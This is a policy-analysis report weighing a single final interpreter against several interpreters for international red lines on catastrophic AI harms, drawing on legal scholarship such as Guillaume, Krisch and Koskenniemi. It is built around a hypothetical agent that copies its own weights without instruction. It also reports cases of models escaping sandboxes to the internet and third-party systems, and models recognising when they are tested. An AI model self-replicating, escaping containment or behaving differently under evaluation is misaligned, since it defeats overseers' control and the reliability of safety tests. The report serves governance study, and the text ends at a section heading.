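# One interpreter or several for prohibitions on catastrophic AI harms

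## What the dispute is about

A red line, in AI policy, is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that is meant to hold however large the expected benefit of crossing it. Proposed red lines usually concern the gravest harms, such as AI systems helping people make biological weapons, attacking critical infrastructure, or spreading beyond human control. Somebody has to decide whether a particular system or experiment falls under a prohibition. In international affairs, several bodies usually do so at once. National regulators, courts, treaty organs, states and the evaluators they appoint may each read the same sentence and act on it. Each is an interpreter, meaning a body whose reading of a prohibition guides or binds conduct. Legal scholars disagree about whether one interpreter should have the last word when readings differ. The disagreement is older than AI, but for some AI harms the consequences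 of a wrong reading would be unusually severe.

In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids AI systems that replicate without human authorisation. A company gives an AI agent a long programming task inside a closed network, a group of machines with no connection to the internet, partly to find out whether the agent will copy itself. Without being told to, the agent copies its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) to a second machine and starts running there as well. The company reports the result to its national regulator and to the technical body that the treaty created.

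The regulator finds no breach, because the company authorised the experiment, knew that copying might happen, and kept the copy inside the building. The treaty body finds a breach, because the engineers authorised a test but no human authorised that copy. The regulator's reading of the text is permissive, meaning that it allows the disputed activity, and the treaty body's reading is strict, meaning that it forbids the activity. Either may be mistaken. If the states that signed the treaty meant to stop such experiments, the regulator has issued a wrongful permission. If they wanted companies to run these tests to catch dangerous systems before release, the treaty body has issued a wrongful prohibition, and the company has lost a way of finding out what its product will do.

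Whether the company may repeat the test on a stronger model depends on the decision rule, which settles which of several readings governs conduct. The regulator's reading governs if one approval is enough, and the treaty body's governs if one objection is enough to block the test. A treaty may state its decision rule, but practice can displace it. A company that can move its machines to the country with the mildest regulator effectively needs only one approval, even if the treaty requires more. Choosing the body most likely to give the answer one wants is called forum shopping.

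Constitutionalists hold that law beyond the state should have a common framework that ranks its institutions and settles their conflicts. In the case of the copying agent, they would want a final interpreter whose reading binds all the others, perhaps a treaty court to which the company or the regulator could appeal. Pluralists prefer what this report calls interpretive pluralism, in which several interpreters read the same prohibition and none has the last word over all the others. They think the continuing disagreement between the regulator and the treaty body is worth keeping, even if one of them has the better reading. Much of international governance already resembles this arrangement more than a hierarchy. Political scientists call a set of overlapping, unranked institutions that govern one subject a regime complex.

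### Why careful drafting does not settle it

Self-replication is a fair test of whether a better-written prohibition could avoid this dispute, because specialists regard it as one of the easier lines to draw. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, contrasts it with "power-seeking". The post raises the question of whether an AI system seeks power when it answers persuasively, or when it gathers more computing capacity to finish a harmless task. It suggests that self-replication may be easier to define technically, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

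Yet the published wordings of this easier line already lead to different conclusions about the invented case. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, gives as an example a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". That wording concerns what a system can do, so on a strict reading the company was in breach before the test began, and the test only proved it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of international dialogues on AI safety, requires human "approval and assistance". A signature on the test plan would then not be enough if no engineer helped with the copying. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* states that AI systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves". This wording does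 not mention authorisation, so whether the company was in breach depends on what "autonomously" means.

None of these is a treaty text, and professional drafters would do better. But the differences arose among people who want much the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, contributed to the Forum's piece and also signed the Global Call. The wordings describe a comparatively clear behaviour, yet they lead to different conclusions in an ordinary laboratory case.

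The OECD post proposes a sensible method for defining vague words. Drafters mark where behaviour is definitely acceptable and where it is definitely unacceptable, then use analysis and case studies to narrow the grey area between them until little ambiguity remains. This works for the cases people think of, but someone still has to interpret the words to decide where each new case belongs. The method is also hard to apply to words whose application depends on circumstances outside the system. The Forum's contributors concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking.

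New techniques create gaps that drafters did not intend. Many agent products now split a job by starting further instances of the same model, which work in parallel and then stop. It is unclear whether this counts as replication, because more instances are running but the model's weights have not moved. An agent might also train a smaller model that does nearly everything the agent can. IDAIS's wording covers that case because it includes new systems of "similar or greater abilities", but a ban on making "copies" probably does not.

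The dispute also concerns evidence, because the regulator's permissive reading depends on the network having been closed, and recent incidents give some reason to check. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and reached Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got from evaluation environments to the internet and entered third parties' systems without authorisation. A test in which nothing goes wrong also proves less than it seems to. UN News' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reported that at a UN meeting in July 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio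 warned of tests showing that frontier models can tell when someone is testing them.

Disagreements about evidence need a different remedy from disagreements about meaning. The regulator and the treaty body might accept the same logs and still differ over whether permission for a test covers everything that happens in it. More logs would not settle that question of meaning. Or they might agree that only an explicit human order counts as authorisation, but differ over whether an engineer's 2 a.m. message was such an order, or whether the second copy ever ran. Better records or an inspector with access to the machines could settle those questions. A final interpreter is chiefly a remedy for disagreements about meaning, because it can declare what the treaty requires but cannot supply missing evidence.

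Disagreements about law and about fact are hard to separate in practice when they concern the burden of proof. IDAIS's signatories say developers must demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The OECD post agrees, and adds that the developers of many current systems based on large language models probably cannot do this. Two interpreters may therefore agree on what every word means and have the same incomplete evidence, yet reach opposite rulings, because one forbids any system that hasn't been shown to be safe while the other requires evidence of danger first. Their disagreement is about law, though it looks like one about facts. When a prohibition covers what a system is capable of, the burden of proof may decide most of the hard cases.

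### Three kinds of harm

How much a wrong reading matters depends on whether anyone can repair the damage, and on how far the damage spreads.

A hiring system that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity does harm that is local and reparable. The World Economic Forum's contributors include discriminatory actions among their possible red lines, and note that protected categories vary widely between jurisdictions, so courts are bound to read such a prohibition differently. If a court wrongly permits the system, a higher court can reverse the ruling, and the employer can reopen the applications and pay compensation. Money and a second chance can make up for most of the loss, though not all of it.

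Harm can also be local and irreparable. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, cited reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and that Ukraine had field-tested such weapons too (Türk (2026), in *HRC 63*). Suppose a prohibition requires "meaningful human control" over lethal weapons, and a military lawyer wrongly decides that an officer's approval of the general target area is enough. Nobody can undo the deaths that follow, but it is still possible to correct the interpretation before the next strike, and to punish or compensate. Other interpreters can also learn from the mistake.

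Pluralism is hardest to defend when the harm is both global and irreversible. An AI system might copy itself across the internet faster than people can find and delete the copies, or it might give a small group the means to start an engineered pandemic. Harm is irreversible here if nobody can restore the earlier state, so correcting the ruling later does not repair it. When the harm is also global, the correction may not even help in the future, because there might be no comparable case or no institution able to hear one.

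Some global harms can be repaired. A faulty AI update that halts card payments everywhere for a day, for example, raises much the same issues as the hiring case, on a larger scale. A wrongful prohibition can also do irreparable harm. If a strict reading delays a medicine that AI would have helped to find, some patients die waiting. Still, a mistaken ban usually leaves people alive who can lift it.

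The hypothetical test shows why the stakes of an interpretation depend on the worst activity it would permit, rather than on the harm in the case at hand. The copy in the closed network hurt no one. But the regulator ruled that permission for a test covers whatever the system does during it, and that ruling will also apply to the next test, on a stronger model, in a network that may be less closed than its engineers believe.

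### Where AI prohibitions stand at the end of 2026

No binding international agreement appears to forbid a specific catastrophic AI behaviour such as self-replication. There is a campaign for one, along with several official appeals, some voluntary promises and a few binding texts that come close.

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, called the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent figures have since signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The signatories urge governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In their account of the next steps, the organisers set a more modest goal for that date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations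 or a ministerial statement launching them. The organisers do not endorse particular red lines and leave definitions to scientists and diplomats.

On enforcement, the organisers write that no single global authority for AI exists. They expect a treaty that national governments turn into domestic law, and an international technical body that verifies compliance. They also want the parties to appoint an independent body to oversee implementation. Each of these institutions would have to interpret the prohibitions, and the organisers do not say whose interpretation prevails. The invented dispute between the regulator and the treaty body could therefore arise in much the same way under their plan.

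In autumn 2026, UN officials asked for agreements on AI that states had not yet made. On 7 September Türk told the Human Rights Council that countries hosting AI, and those in its supply chains, should unite around agreed red lines, with independent verification. In October the Council adopted its first resolution on AI's effects on human rights, which is not binding on states and calls for a ban on applications contrary to those rights, as Kaya reported in *BM’den yapay zekâ uyarısı* (2026). On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of verifying risks and independent oversight, and repeated his plea for talks on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every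 country has a voice, is due in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the binding text that comes nearest to an international prohibition on catastrophic AI harms. The Global Call's organisers describe it as the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state therefore has to consider red lines but decides for itself where to draw them. If parties disagree about the Convention's meaning, they negotiate or turn to a conference of all the parties, which can make recommendations, but no court has authority over them. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons bind their members and cover a weapon regardless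 of who or what helped design it, but they do not regulate AI systems as such. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses outright within the Union. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. That agreement is a political commitment, and if the two governments disagreed about whether a piece of targeting software violated it, no third body would have authority to decide.

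The companies that build the most capable systems have made promises to the American government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six firms (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. According to Mascellino, the accord asks each company for internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no court and no ranking of institutions.

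Its closest equivalent to a red line is the commitment that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The meaning of "unintended" is as open to dispute as that of "without authorisation". The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The "critical areas" that the controls must cover were still not fully defined in early December, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the American outlet Semafor. Each of the six companies will therefore have its own board and auditor interpreting the same short text, with nobody above them. This is a weak form of interpretive pluralism,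 since each company hires the auditor that judges it.

The choice between one interpreter and several is still open for the most important prohibitions, and states negotiating a treaty will have to make it, even if only by leaving the point out. The dispute is about whether the case for several interpreters holds when a single wrongful permission could cause global, irreparable harm. Pluralists argue that several interpreters learn faster because they can try different readings and compare the results, and that they can notice and contest one another's mistakes. They also argue that states, companies and the public accept a prohibition more widely when no single body controls its meaning, because some of them are sure to distrust any one body.

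## The case for one final interpreter

On 27 October 2000, Gilbert Guillaume, then president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, told the legal committee of the UN General Assembly that the number of international courts was growing but no one had decided how they related to one another. The speech, *The Proliferation of International Judicial Bodies* (2000), clearly describes what can go wrong when several courts apply the same law and none ranks above the others, though it does not mention constitutionalism.

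For a long time, the ICJ and its predecessor were almost the only international courts. By 2000 there were human rights courts in Europe and the Americas, a tribunal for the law of the sea in Hamburg, a dispute system at the World Trade Organization, and UN criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. Guillaume thought most of this growth was reasonable. States were cooperating on more subjects, some of them technical, and companies and private individuals wanted to bring cases that a court for states could not hear.

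Guillaume argues that the trouble begins when two courts can hear the same dispute, because whoever files the case can then choose between them. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand went to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg over Japan's fishing for bluefin tuna. Guillaume suspected that they chose it mainly because its interim orders were easy to enforce. The tribunal granted them an interim order, which an arbitral tribunal later revoked.

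Guillaume conceded that such competition can stimulate judges' imagination. But he thought that every court tends, knowingly or not, to measure its worth by how often litigants come to it, and that a court wanting more cases may shape its rulings to attract them. Interpreters of an AI prohibition would face similar temptations. A regulator may want laboratories to stay in the country. The White House accord's auditors are under more direct pressure than a judge who wants more cases, because their clients pay them. Whether forum shopping favours strict or permissive readings depends on who chooses the forum. Australia and New Zealand sought a restriction, but a company deciding where to put its machines usually wants a permissive reading.

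Overlapping courts can also contradict each other. National legal systems deal with this by ranking their courts and by stopping one court from hearing a case that another is hearing or has already decided. Guillaume thought the international system had far too few such rules. His main example was the Tadić case of 1999, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal openly declined to follow the ICJ's Nicaragua judgment on when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group it supports. He blamed specialisation, because courts that deal with one subject tend to favour it and risk losing "the overall perspective". Something similar could happen with the copying agent, since a cybersecurity agency would probably focus on whether the network was sealed, and a product-safety regulator on the value of testing before release.

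Guillaume gave little evidence of actual conflict between courts. He cited two examples of courts departing from the ICJ's case law, and he counted some 15 ICJ judgments that refer to other courts' rulings, which suggests that judges were trying to stay consistent with one another. Two conflicts are tolerable in ordinary litigation, but less so if a single wrongful permission can defeat the purpose of a prohibition.

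Guillaume argued that before creating a court, states should ask whether an existing one could do the job. He also wanted judges to follow one another's rulings and talk more, but feared this would not be enough, because institutions tend to act independently. A right of appeal to the ICJ would come closest to a final interpreter, but he was not sure states had the will to create it. He therefore returned to his predecessor's proposal from the year before, that other courts ask the ICJ for its opinion on doubtful points of general international law. The model was the European Union, where national courts may, and sometimes must, refer questions about EU law to the European Court of Justice. That court's answers are binding, but the ICJ's advisory opinions generally are not, so Guillaume's version would depend on other courts choosing to defer.

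A reference procedure would suit the case of the copying agent. The regulator would pause, ask whether permission for a test covers everything the agent does during it, and apply the answer to the logs. It would need the answer faster than EU references usually provide one, since they often take more than a year, and by then the company may have a much stronger model to test.

It is also unclear which court should answer. A new treaty court for AI would be the sort of specialist body that worried Guillaume. The ICJ would take a broader view of the law, but it has no particular knowledge of AI agents. Since only states can be parties to its cases, neither the company nor the regulator could bring a case there.

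### Who gains when nobody has the last word

Guillaume was mostly concerned with international courts, but national bodies can set an international rule aside too. Tom de Boer, then a master's student in international law at Amsterdam, used this point to object to the view of Nico Krisch, a legal scholar who would leave ultimate authority beyond the state unsettled. In *Pluralism’s Promise*, a reply to de Boer's review essay *The Limits of Legal Pluralism* (2012), Krisch quotes de Boer as wanting "hard guarantees in the form of legal norms". In a further response, *How Radical Pluralism Bites Its Own Tail* (2012), de Boer argued that without such guarantees, national governments and judges would weigh international duties against domestic interests, with nothing above them to determine how much the duties count. Powerful states, which already have the most influence over new rules, could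 also ignore rules that got in their way. De Boer thought this would harm people whom the law protects against states, such as refugees, and he feared that international law itself might not survive.

The objection is more serious for a red line than for most rules, because a red line is meant to exclude such weighing of advantages and disadvantages. If each national regulator may decide how much the prohibition counts, it can reintroduce that weighing through interpretation. The regulator in the hypothetical case may have read "authorisation" generously because it thought the test was useful. If so, it weighed advantages and disadvantages but presented its ruling as an interpretation of a word.

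Krisch calls de Boer's picture of the possible consequences "not implausible", and accepts that in a pluralist order no outside legal constraint would keep any part of the system from getting things wrong. He answers that a group of powerful countries would most likely write a constitution, and that it would serve their interests. De Boer agrees that powerful states shape international law, but finds it hard to see how making the law more political would help the weak. He also thinks a hierarchy leaves room for disagreement. Under the margin of appreciation doctrine, for example, an international court allows national authorities some latitude but decides for itself how much.

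De Boer suggested that national courts might resist some UN Security Council decisions to make up for the flaw of the veto. Krisch found a weakness in this suggestion. If national courts may disobey in bad cases, somebody has to judge which cases are bad, and the hierarchy no longer settles that. A constitutionalist who wants a final interpreter for AI prohibitions therefore has to decide whether its rulings bind even when they seem plainly wrong.

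The political theorist David Held reached a similar position from democratic theory. *Cosmopolitanism* (Held 2003) starts from the principle that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to influence it, directly or through representatives. Held concluded that decisions should be made as locally as possible, but at a level that includes the people they affect. On this view, a city or state should handle policing, while a larger body should handle world health. Held expected endless disputes about which level should handle what, but thought it better to have them "in a clear public framework" than to leave them to dominant states or market-based organisations.

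Held (2005), in *Principles of Cosmopolitanism Order*, argues that people need shared ground rules for settling disputes precisely because their views conflict. This is a reply to the usual objection that the world is too divided for common principles. Krisch (2022), in *The case for pluralism in postnational law*, treats Held's design as a good example of constitutionalism, which aims to replace institutions shaped by accident and power with ones people can justify to each other.

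Under Held's principle, who should judge an AI harm depends on whom it affects. A biased hiring system mainly affects job applicants, so a national court can sensibly judge it. An agent that might spread across the internet could affect everybody, and on Held's view one country's regulator should not accept that risk for everyone else. Leaving the question to auditors whom the companies pay is close to what he meant by leaving it to the market. However, the argument supports a common public framework more strongly than a single court. Held's proposals include a global assembly, regional parliaments and cross-border referendums, and a framework of that kind could still contain several interpreters.

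### Why a red line needs one reading

These arguments apply equally to rules on fishing quotas and rules on engineered pandemics. Constitutionalists have further reasons to want a single reading of a prohibition on catastrophic harm, because the prohibition has to work before anyone breaks it.

A prohibition deters only if people know beforehand what it forbids. Suppose a company expects to gain $40 million from a replication test and would pay a fine of $60 million if the test turned out to be a breach. If the company is sure that the strict reading governs and that inspectors would find out, it won't run the test. If two official readings, one strict and one lenient, are equally likely to prevail, the expected fine falls to $30 million and the test is worth running. The fine would then have to exceed $80 million to deter the company. Legislators can raise fines for ordinary offences, but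 a fine can't take more than a company has, which may be far less than the damage from a catastrophe.

Official permission can also protect the company from later punishment. Courts in several countries, including the United States and Canada, are sometimes unwilling to punish a defendant who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that the conduct was lawful. The company would cite its regulator's letter as that assurance. Even if the treaty body had the better reading of the prohibition, it might be unable to get anyone punished for ignoring it.

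Two readings of a prohibition do not always weaken deterrence. If either body can impose a penalty alone, a cautious company will avoid whatever either forbids. The two bodies together will then wrongly prohibit more conduct, including tests that would have revealed a dangerous model. A final interpreter gives companies no certainty until it has ruled. If it hears cases only after a company has acted, the first company to run such a test will know no more about the law than it does now. Deterrence therefore requires an interpreter that answers questions before companies act.

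States also need reassurance, because even those that would like to hold back may not dare to if they think a rival will overtake them. Imagine two states deciding whether to let their laboratories work on self-replicating agents. Each values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it goes ahead alone, 2 if both go ahead, and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose one state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4*p* and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

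Now suppose the state thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its rival will obey the treaty as the rival understands it. With one strict reading in force, *p* is 0.9 and the state holds back. With two readings in circulation, and only a 60 per cent chance that the rival has adopted the strict one, *p* falls to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the state goes ahead. The figures are invented, but an agreement can fail in this way even when both states want restraint and keep their word, because they have promised different things. Inspectors would not help much, since they would find each state complying with its own reading. A common interpreter would help, provided each state believed the other would accept the interpreter's rulings.

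Speed also matters, because other governments and companies can contain a runaway system only if they recognise the breach in time. Under the treaty body's reading, the breach occurs when the agent makes its first unapproved copy inside the closed network, whereas under the regulator's it occurs only when a copy leaves the building.

Suppose the company repeats the test with a stronger model. The treaty body sees the first copy and asks for the machines to be shut down, but the regulator tells other governments that there has been no breach. The firms that connect the building to the internet hesitate to cut off a paying customer who has official permission. Some hours later a copy gets out, and both bodies agree that there has been a breach. If the number of copies then doubled every six hours, there would be about 4,000 after three days. While the two bodies disagreed about the word "authorisation",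 they would have lost the only period in which switching off a few machines was enough.

Courts are not designed to act this quickly. A final interpreter can settle beforehand what counts as an emergency, but some other body probably has to declare one. In the tuna case, Australia and New Zealand might have waited longer for any order if only the second tribunal had existed. For emergencies, the constitutionalist case supports an interpretation that everyone knows in advance, and it is compatible with letting several bodies order a temporary stop.

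A shared reading can also be wrong. If a treaty court adopted the regulator's view, companies would know the rule, rivals would trust each other to follow it, and everyone would know when to raise the alarm. But laboratories in every member state could then run the dangerous tests without thinking they were doing anything wrong. Deterrence, reassurance and quick recognition are reasons for interpreters to agree, but they don't make the agreed reading correct.

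### Whether the worry is about one court's position

Guillaume soon met a sceptical response. Koskenniemi and Leino (2002), in *Fragmentation of International Law?*, observed that successive ICJ presidents had complained about new tribunals in three consecutive General Assembly speeches, but that hardly anyone else shared their alarm. Most academic commentators saw the new tribunals as a minor problem or even a healthy development. The article notes that the presidents' few allies included some suspected war criminals in The Hague, whose lawyers wanted the Yugoslavia tribunal to follow the ICJ.

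Koskenniemi and Leino accept Guillaume's point that specialised courts favour their own disciplines, but they apply it to the ICJ as well. The ICJ specialises in disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and it tends to look for compromises between state interests. When its presidents propose that other courts send it their difficult questions, they are trying to secure its place at the top. On this view, the clash between the ICJ and the Yugoslavia tribunal over Tadić was a political disagreement. The ICJ's test made it easier for a state to fight through a proxy without answering for what the proxy did, and the tribunal wanted to close that gap. Ranking the courts would have decided which policy won while appearing only to make the law consistent. There was also no earlier unity to restore, since the ICJ had never headed a universal hierarchy.

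One detail in the article is unfair to Guillaume. Koskenniemi and Leino quote him as fearing "loss of overall control", and suggest that judges in The Hague really feared "loss of control *by me*". In the ICJ's text of the speech, the phrase is "loss of the overall perspective", a more modest complaint. The correction does not undermine their argument, because it rests mainly on what the presidents proposed.

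A final interpreter would probably not be neutral. A treaty court for AI would have its own outlook, depending on whether its members were diplomats, human rights lawyers or former employees of AI companies. States that set up such a court would be choosing whose priorities prevail when the treaty's text does not settle a question.

A judge with an interest in uniformity may still be right about its value. Koskenniemi and Leino write that there is little virtue in applying unjust or unworkable law coherently, which is hard to dispute. But their examples come mostly from trade, human rights and war crimes, where the institutions wanted different things and often ruled long after the events. Two states that both want to avoid uncontrolled replication gain something from sharing an interpretation even if neither thinks it ideal, and they need it before the next test. How far this answers the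 critics depends on how much the states agree. The regulator and the treaty body both oppose runaway AI, but they differ over how much danger is acceptable in order to learn about it, which is a political disagreement of the kind Koskenniemi and Leino describe.

They also pointed out that by 2002 no tribunal had shown any interest in submitting its jurisdiction to the ICJ's scrutiny. The constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO) had allowed it since 1946 to refer disputes about interpretation to the court, but it had never done so, because the governments, employers and unions that negotiate its texts did not want judges to make the final decision on what they meant. The ILO first used the power in November 2023, when it asked whether its 1948 convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, a question employers and workers had been fighting over openly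 since 2012. If an AI treaty merely permitted such references, the company could have built several more models before anyone asked the court about the copying agent. Constitutionalists would have to make the reference compulsory and suspend the disputed test until the court answered.

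## The case for several interpreters

A compulsory reference would give one court power over every government's reading of the treaty. Krisch doubts that any court could hold that power in a world this divided. *The case for pluralism in postnational law* examines the problem through divided countries, because they have already tried most ways of putting rival communities under one constitution.

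A divided country can give each large group a veto over common decisions, or it can leave most decisions to the groups. Vetoes protect minorities but risk deadlock. Arend Lijphart, the political scientist best known for defending them, thought they worked best with no more than four main groups. Leaving decisions to the groups avoids some of the deadlock, but someone must still settle who decides when the central government and a group both claim authority. Canada's federal government claimed the right to settle this in the 1980s and 1990s, when Québec insisted that it could secede on its own decision, and Krisch thinks this only antagonised the province further. A global constitution would have to hold together nearly two hundred states. Krisch concludes that its designers would either override people's attachment to their own countries or make so many concessions to it that little would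 remain of the reasoned order they wanted.

He therefore asks whether an order in which nobody settles the ranking might be good in itself. Most earlier writers on pluralism had only described such an order, often with some regret.

### One text or several legal orders

The term "pluralism" covers two different arrangements. In what Krisch calls institutional pluralism, several bodies disagree within a framework they all accept. His example is the legal scholar Daniel Halberstam's account of the United States, where Congress, the President and the Supreme Court may each claim authority to interpret the Constitution. Nobody has finally settled which prevails, but all three argue from the same document.

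In systemic pluralism, the bodies do not even share a document. National courts in the European Union tend to trace the force of EU law to their own constitutions, which allowed their countries to join. The EU's institutions treat the EU treaties as independent of national law and superior to it. Each view makes sense from its own starting point, and there is no other body of law that could decide between them. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who first described the EU in this way, later worried about conflicts and came to think that international law supplied a common framework. Krisch defends MacCormick's earlier, systemic view over institutional pluralism, which he thinks mostly continues constitutionalism with a looser hierarchy.

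In the case of the copying agent, the regulator and the treaty body are interpreting the same sentence of the same treaty, so their dispute belongs to institutional pluralism. It would become a case of systemic pluralism if the regulator claimed that its national constitution prevailed over the treaty whenever the two conflicted. The two bodies could then agree completely on what the prohibition means and still give the company opposite instructions. Someone who wants several interpreters of a single AI treaty is therefore defending a weaker position than Krisch's and needs only some of his arguments.

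### Learning from different readings

Krisch argues that constitutions adapt poorly because they preserve the circumstances in which people wrote them. In the late eighteenth century, the American states were close enough in population for equal representation in the Senate to seem tolerable. The differences are now huge, but the rule is so hard to change that reform is very unlikely. Krisch expects this problem to be worse beyond the state, where institutions and ideas of justice change faster than they do in most countries. If the relations between institutions stay open, people can renegotiate them without a formal amendment.

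An open structure may also help people learn. Here Krisch relies on the work of Charles Sabel, a legal scholar and social scientist. In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) described a pattern of rule-making they found across the EU, in fields from drug authorisation to maritime safety. They call it experimentalist governance, and describe it as "a machine for learning from diversity". Member states and EU institutions agree on a broad goal, such as "good water status", and on ways to measure progress. National bodies then pursue the goal by their own methods. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly and defend them before peers who have tried something else. Finally, the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures, and bring in newcomers whose views they have come to need.

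An AI treaty built in this way might set the goal that no AI system spreads beyond human control. One regulator could permit replication tests in closed networks, another could require an engineer to approve every copy, and a third could ban the tests for the most capable models. All three would report how many unapproved copies appeared, how many came close to escaping, and which dangerous models their rules had caught before release. After two years, the figures might show that approving each copy prevented as many escapes as the ban while still letting companies find out what their models would do. If a treaty court had imposed one of these rules at the start, regulators would have no results from other rules to compare it with.

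Sabel and Zeitlin think experimentalism requires only that policymakers recognise they do not know how to reach their goals and that no participant is strong enough to impose a solution alone. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) later argued that the method suits transnational problems particularly well because no sovereign has the authority to set common goals across countries.

The EU evidence supports Krisch less than he suggests. Sabel and Zeitlin aimed to show that a pattern of design existed, and did not try to assess how well it worked, because the evidence was too thin. The pattern is also quite hierarchical, since EU institutions issue the common frameworks and oversee their enforcement. Under the telecommunications rules of 2002, for example, national regulators had to circulate draft measures that could affect the single market, and the European Commission could require them to withdraw a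 draft. National bodies could experiment with methods because a body above them could stop an experiment that damaged the common project, so the EU example supports institutional pluralism at most.

*Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Burca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) describes a global example, the Montreal Protocol, which has been in force since 1989 and phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The states negotiating it agreed that the chemicals were a threat, but not on how serious the threat was or whether industry could find substitutes, so they allowed exceptions for "essential" uses. Committees for sectors such as solvents and refrigerants, made up of industrial users, regulators and standard-setters, visit factories and run pilot projects to find out whether a substitute exists. If none is ready, they can grant an exemption or more time. The parties also reassess the controls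 every four years in light of new science. What counts as essential therefore changes with what engineers can do, without a treaty amendment each time.

AI regulators could treat a word like "authorisation" similarly, with technical committees updating how it applies as agents change. But the Protocol's members also faced threats of trade sanctions and lost funding if they did not cooperate. De Burca and colleagues call such a threat a penalty default, an outcome that no party wants and that follows if cooperation fails. They doubt that experimentalism will thrive where no such threat works, states are in serious conflict over who gains and loses, and mistakes are serious and irreversible.

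Krisch also cautions that adaptability is a virtue "only in certain, potentially quite limited conditions". It is valuable when the people involved respond to argument and share what they know, and when society is moving in a good direction. If powerful interests push the other way, rigid rules may be better. For example, if a regulator is free to tighten its reading of "authorisation" after an alarming test, lobbyists could also persuade it to relax that reading.

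### Who can object to a ruling

The argument from contestation starts from the suspicion that constitutions mostly record the wishes of whoever was powerful when they were written. The weak form of the argument, which extends Krisch's reply to de Boer, is about timing. If powerful states wrote a constitution now, they would make their present advantages permanent. Some scholars already read the UN Charter as a world constitution, and Krisch objects that this gives more legitimacy to an unequal structure in which a few states hold vetoes. On this view, it is better to leave the question of final authority open until a fairer settlement is possible. An AI court created now would raise the same worry, because the governments that host the leading developers would have a large say in who sat on it. Krisch finds this argument powerful but temporary, since it gives no reason to prefer pluralism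 once world politics has become fairer.

The strong form is that such a time will never come. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that apparent consensus usually hides the dominance of the people who shaped it. Ran Hirschl compared countries that had recently given judges power to review legislation and concluded that political elites had used the reform to protect their position. If Mouffe and Hirschl are right, weaker groups will always need some legal route that the dominant institutions do not control.

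Krisch does not fully accept this either. Powerful states sometimes make concessions to win acceptance for a constitution, and weaker ones can later use those concessions in ways nobody intended. Several legal orders don't guarantee a hearing, and a victory in one may not carry over to another, as the legal scholar Balakrishnan Rajagopal found when he studied social activists in India. Krisch thinks the balance depends on how unequal the parties are, and he considers them unequal enough at the global level to favor pluralism.

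An independent interpreter can protect an individual's rights, as the case of Yassin Kadi shows. The UN Security Council had listed Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. In 2005 the EU's lower court gave his rights little protection because it ranked UN obligations above them. In 2008 the European Court of Justice refused to treat the UN Charter as superior and applied the fundamental rights in EU law. Krisch cites the case as evidence that people can benefit when legal orders compete. However, the precedent could either help or weaken an AI red line. The court had loosened a security measure, and another court might use the same independence to protect a company's right to run a test that the treaty body had forbidden.

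Krisch's argument from checks and balances is about who has the right to decide. A national parliament lets citizens take part in politics, but foreigners affected by its decisions have no vote. A global body can include everyone affected, but it is too remote for most people to influence. Regional bodies share both weaknesses to some degree. Since each level has only a partial claim to authority, Krisch would favor none of them. No level could dictate or veto a decision, and each could keep challenging the others until they reached a settlement, which might be only provisional. He rejects giving everyone a veto because so many players would block one another.

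In the case of the copying agent, if no level can veto a decision, the treaty body's objection starts a dispute but does not by itself stop the test. The rule for making decisions during the dispute remains unsettled.

### Overlapping courts as a safeguard

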